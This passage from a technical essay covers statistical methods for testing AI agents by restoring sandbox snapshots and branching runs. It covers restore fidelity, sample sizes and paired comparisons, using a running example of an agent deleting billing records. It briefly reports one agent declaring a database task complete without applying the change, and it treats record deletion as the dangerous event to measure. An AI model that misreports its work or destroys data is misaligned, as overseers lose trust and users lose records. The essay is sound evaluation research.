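The prefixes also have to be independent. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, tested whether leftovers in reused sandboxes changed how code was graded. An ordinary reset led to 64 wrong results in 787 gradings, while a reset that also checked the sandbox's state led to none. Zero errors in 787 independent gradings would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.4%, but the gradings came from only 86 tasks, so the limit is 3.4% per task. The limit is even higher in smaller tests. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which examines how agent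 frameworks restart after an interruption, notes that 40 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 9%.

Playback misses some problems no matter how many prefixes the tester uses. It doesn't check whether the model receives the right context, and a single restored copy can't reveal conflicts between 200 copies running together. The tester also needs a substitute for the payments service, since playback could issue a recorded refund again.

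### Copies that agree with each other

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* why restoring a snapshot several times and checking that the copies behave alike may not be enough. They used a simulated tool environment in which calls fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed program that knows the right actions and retries failed calls. They compared the original continuation from each of 24 saved states with restored ones.

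Every restored copy had exactly the same saved data as the original, and the five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But the restored continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The environment used a random-number generator to produce the failures, and the snapshot didn't include the generator's position. Each copy restarted the generator from the same seed, so all five had the same failures, while the original continued from a later point in the sequence. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference.

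These mismatches are a fault in debugging but less worrying when estimating a rate, because a branch can draw different random numbers and still be faithful. Two unrelated sequences of failures would have differed in about 11 and 20 of the 24 states, close to what Pakhomov and Nijkamp observed. The main risk to a rate estimate is that all the copies draw the same random numbers, as when 200 billing branches share a generator. When commands involve chance, the tester should either restore the random state for an exact comparison or compare frequencies over many runs.

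The program kept retrying until it succeeded, so the final grade never differed, and comparing grades alone would not have revealed the problem. Crab's perfect recovery score could miss similar problems, because Wu and colleagues scored playback by whether the task succeeded.

In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database by copying its files back, but the running program kept using the version in its memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original. After they fixed this, all 25 restored copies, from five tasks, matched. Some testers check the restored environment before every branch. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how agents continue work that another agent has started. It restores running virtual machines and confirms that their services still respond, which detects a dead server but not one with the wrong data.

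### Comparing restored runs with unbroken ones

The second test includes the model. At the end of turn 36, the tester takes a snapshot and lets the original run finish. They then restore the snapshot and let the model continue from it once. A live state can be continued only once, because the first new command changes it. The tester can't collect 200 unbroken endings from one prefix, so they have to collect one from each of many prefixes.

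If the restore is faithful, the two endings in a pair have the same chance of failure. Among pairs in which only one ending fails, it should be the restored one about half the time. Let d be the share of such pairs and Δ the true difference between the two failure rates. With m pairs, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(d/m). For an 80% chance of detection, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, as in the calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues. The tester therefore needs

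m ≈ 7.84 d / Δ² pairs.

The table assumes that every prefix has the same chance of the event.

| Event after turn 36 | Unbroken runs | Restored runs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent restarts the database | 0% | 20% | About 40 |
| Agent finishes the repair | 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| Agent deletes records | 3% | 6% | About 750 |
| Agent deletes records | 3% | 4% | About 5,300 |

Each pair takes 44 turns, 36 for the prefix and four for each ending. Even the test with 750 pairs takes 33,000 turns, about 40 times as many as the 200 billing branches. It therefore makes more sense to test a snapshot system once on a broad set of tasks than before every experiment. The tester should also count events that a bad restore would make common, such as error messages or repairs in the first new turn.

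A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. To claim that a restore is accurate enough, the tester should choose a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp plan an experiment on edited histories with 288 saved states and three continuations for each version of the history. They calculate that it could detect differences of 8 to 10 points. Confirming that two versions are within 5 points of each other would take about 1,500 effective pairs, roughly three times what the design provides.

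The second test can miss differences that cancel out, such as a restore that makes the agent more careful on some tasks and less careful on others. It can also miss faults that depend on delay. If the tester restores each snapshot after a minute, the login token will still work, but it may have expired by the time the real branches start the next day. The restored runs should therefore start after the same delay as the planned branches, with the same number running at once.

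No published study appears to have run this test with a live model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say the effect of their mismatches on a model's behaviour is unmeasured. They also examined several methods that restart agents from intermediate points, and found none that reported a measured agreement rate between restored and original runs. Shen and colleagues compare restarts from step 0 with the original runs, but at that point the agent hasn't yet changed anything that a restore could lose.

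A few experiments compare restore methods with each other. *Returning to Development States* (2026) had agents continue a database task from either a full snapshot or a copy of the code changes alone. Four of the five attempts from the snapshot succeeded, and none of the five from the code changes did, because only the snapshot contained the database that the grader checked. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about 5% of the time. The one failure from the snapshot was the agent's mistake. It read an unfinished database change and declared the task complete without applying it. An agent could make the same mistake without any restore, which is why the comparison with unbroken runs matters.

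### Why a thousand branches can be worth 183 runs

Suppose the branches pass these tests, and the tester now wants the overall rate at which the agent deletes records. They run the task m times up to turn 36 and start k branches from each prefix. Let pᵢ be the chance of a deletion from prefix i. A prefix's measured rate varies for two reasons: pᵢ differs from prefix to prefix, and k branches give only a rough estimate of it. Averaging over the prefixes gives

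Var(estimated rate) = V_b / m + V_w / (mk).

V_b is the variance of pᵢ between prefixes. V_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single branch within a prefix. Adding branches reduces only the second term.

Suppose that 2% of prefixes lead to a deletion half the time and the rest never do. Perhaps in those 2% the agent has decided that some customers are duplicates. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, and the two variances are

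V_b = 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049,

V_w = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005.

With 100 prefixes and 10 branches each, the variance is 0.0049/100 + 0.005/1,000 = 0.000054, so the standard error is 0.73 percentage points. A tester who treated the 1,000 branches as independent would calculate 0.31 points, which is far too low. The tester can avoid this error without knowing V_b or V_w by treating each prefix's rate as one observation and dividing the standard deviation of the m rates by √m.

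The 100 prefixes and 1,000 endings take 100 × 36 + 1,000 × 4 = 7,600 turns, the same as 190 full runs. But 190 independent runs have a standard error of 0.72 points, so branching gains nothing for this purpose.

### The best number of branches

Fewer branches per prefix do better. Let a be the number of turns before the branch point and b the number after it. Each prefix then takes a + kb turns, and a budget of C turns covers m = C / (a + kb) prefixes. Substituting this into the variance gives

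(V_b + V_w / k)(a + kb) / C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k: V_b·b·k, which grows with k, and V_w·a/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of branches is

k = √( (V_w / V_b) × (a / b) ).

In the example, this is √(1.02 × 9), or about 3. The next table compares different values of k for about 7,600 turns.

| Branches per prefix | Prefixes | Standard error, in percentage points |
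|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent runs) | 190 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 32 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 9 | 2.34 |

Even the best choice reduces the standard error by only about a tenth. Branching at turn 20 wouldn't help, because a and b would then be equal and the best k would be about 1.

The gain is larger if most of the luck comes after the branch point. Suppose 20% of prefixes have a 5% chance of a deletion, so the overall rate is still 1%. V_b falls to 0.0004 and V_w rises to 0.0095, so the best number of branches is about 15. At the same cost, the standard error is 0.36 points, half that of independent runs. A tester can estimate the two variances from a small pilot, but the estimates will be misleading if the pilot includes no dangerous prefix.

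### Studying a dangerous state

Branching is much more useful once the tester has found a dangerous prefix and wants to know how dangerous it is. In the first example, 200 branches from such a prefix would measure its 50% deletion rate with a standard error of 3.5 points, and would take 836 turns. Fresh runs reach a dangerous prefix only 2% of the time, so observing 200 such decisions would take about 10,000 runs, or 400,000 turns. Finding the first deletion takes about 100 fresh runs on average, or 4,000 turns, so branching takes far fewer turns even when that search is included.

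The result applies only to that prefix. Choosing prefixes because their original runs failed also favours those most likely to lead to failure. If 1% of prefixes have a 90% chance of a deletion and another 1% have a 10% chance, the average across the two groups is 50%, but nine in ten failed runs come from the first group, so branches from the prefixes of failed runs will delete records 82% of the time.

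Shen and colleagues use branches to find where a failed run lost its chance of success. They start 8 continuations from each of several points and up to 32 around the largest drop in success rate, for an average of 331 per failed run. When four AI judges label the step they consider the first mistake, 66% of the labels fall on steps after which the measured chance of success is no lower than before. With 16 continuations on each side, the standard error of a drop can be as large as 18 percentage points, so some of those steps may have done modest harm. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how a suspected mistake affects the chance of success before trying to fix it.

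A tester can also concentrate branches on dangerous-looking prefixes without distorting the estimated overall rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each branch a weight. Suppose 100 billing runs reach turn 20, and in four of them the agent is looking up how to delete rows. The tester starts 50 branches from those four, which share 4% of the weight, or 0.08% each. Another 50 branches from the other 96 runs share the remaining 96%, or 1.92% each. If 10 branches in the first group and none in the second delete records, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.08% = 0.8%.

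The estimate is right on average even if the warning sign is useless, but a bad sign makes it less precise, since a single deletion in the second group would add 1.92 points. The method repeats the redistribution at several stages, so it can also make the estimate depend less on which runs happen to reach a dangerous state. Liu and colleagues applied it to single responses, using the model's internal activity as the warning sign. To do the same, a tester would need access to that activity and, for an agent, a sandbox snapshot at every split.

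### Comparing two models or fixes

Starting two versions of an agent from the same saved states removes much of the luck from the comparison. If one version happens to get an unusually dangerous prefix, so does the other. The variance of the measured difference is

Var(p_A − p_B) / m + (V_w,A + V_w,B) / (mk),

where p_A and p_B are the two versions' failure chances from the same prefix.

Suppose a fix halves the chance of a deletion in the dangerous 2% of prefixes, from 50% to 25%, so the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the tester gives each version its own 100 prefixes, with 10 branches each, the standard error of the difference is 0.84 points. If both versions use the same 100 prefixes, the standard error falls to 0.46 points and the test needs 3,600 fewer turns. That is still too imprecise to confirm a difference of half a point, because 98 or so of the prefixes are safe with or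 without the fix. With 200 branches per version from one dangerous prefix, the expected difference is 25 points and the standard error is 4.7, so the improvement would be obvious.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) make such comparisons on a larger scale in *SecondChance*. They saved the state at 129 points just after an agent had made a mistake, such as changing the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from there. Each of the 5,760 continuations received one of four levels of help, from none to a repair plan. The software checks each restored state before the model acts. In one group of tasks, the models made 228 runs at each level of help, starting from errors known to be fixable. They corrected the error in 10 of the 228 runs without help and in 70 of the 228 with a repair plan. Telling them only that an error had occurred, or where it was, made almost no difference.

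Each model tried each combination only once, so the results are weak evidence about any single saved moment. Most of the models also continued from a history that another model had written. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a model might rarely reach that position on its own. Testing the billing fix from turn 36 has the same limit. If the fix works by keeping the agent out of dangerous states before then, branches from turn 36 can't show the benefit, and the tester has to compare complete runs.

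Using the same random seeds for both versions can make a paired comparison more precise. Suppose the choice at turn 37 depends on one random number between 0 and 1. The old version deletes records if the number is below 0.03, and the new version if it is below 0.02. With a shared number, the two versions differ in only 1% of pairs, and in those pairs only the old version deletes records. The variance of the difference per pair is 0.0099, compared with 0.0487 for separate numbers, so the tester needs about a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

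Sharing a seed helps only while the same random number affects the same choice in both versions. Once the versions write different tokens, their contexts differ and later random numbers no longer apply to matching choices. Shared seeds therefore help most when the change is small and the decision comes soon after the branch point. They do little for two models with different tokenizers. Shared seeds can also align chance events in the environment, such as tool failures, but each source of chance needs its own random sequence. Otherwise, an extra command in one branch would shift the numbers used for later events. Each pair of runs still needs a new seed, or all the pairs will use the same random numbers.

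Using shared seeds also requires repeatable inference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests to a hosted model with the same seed and got a different response in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. A tester who can't control the seed can still compare the two versions from the same prefixes, which removes the largest shared source of luck in the billing example.
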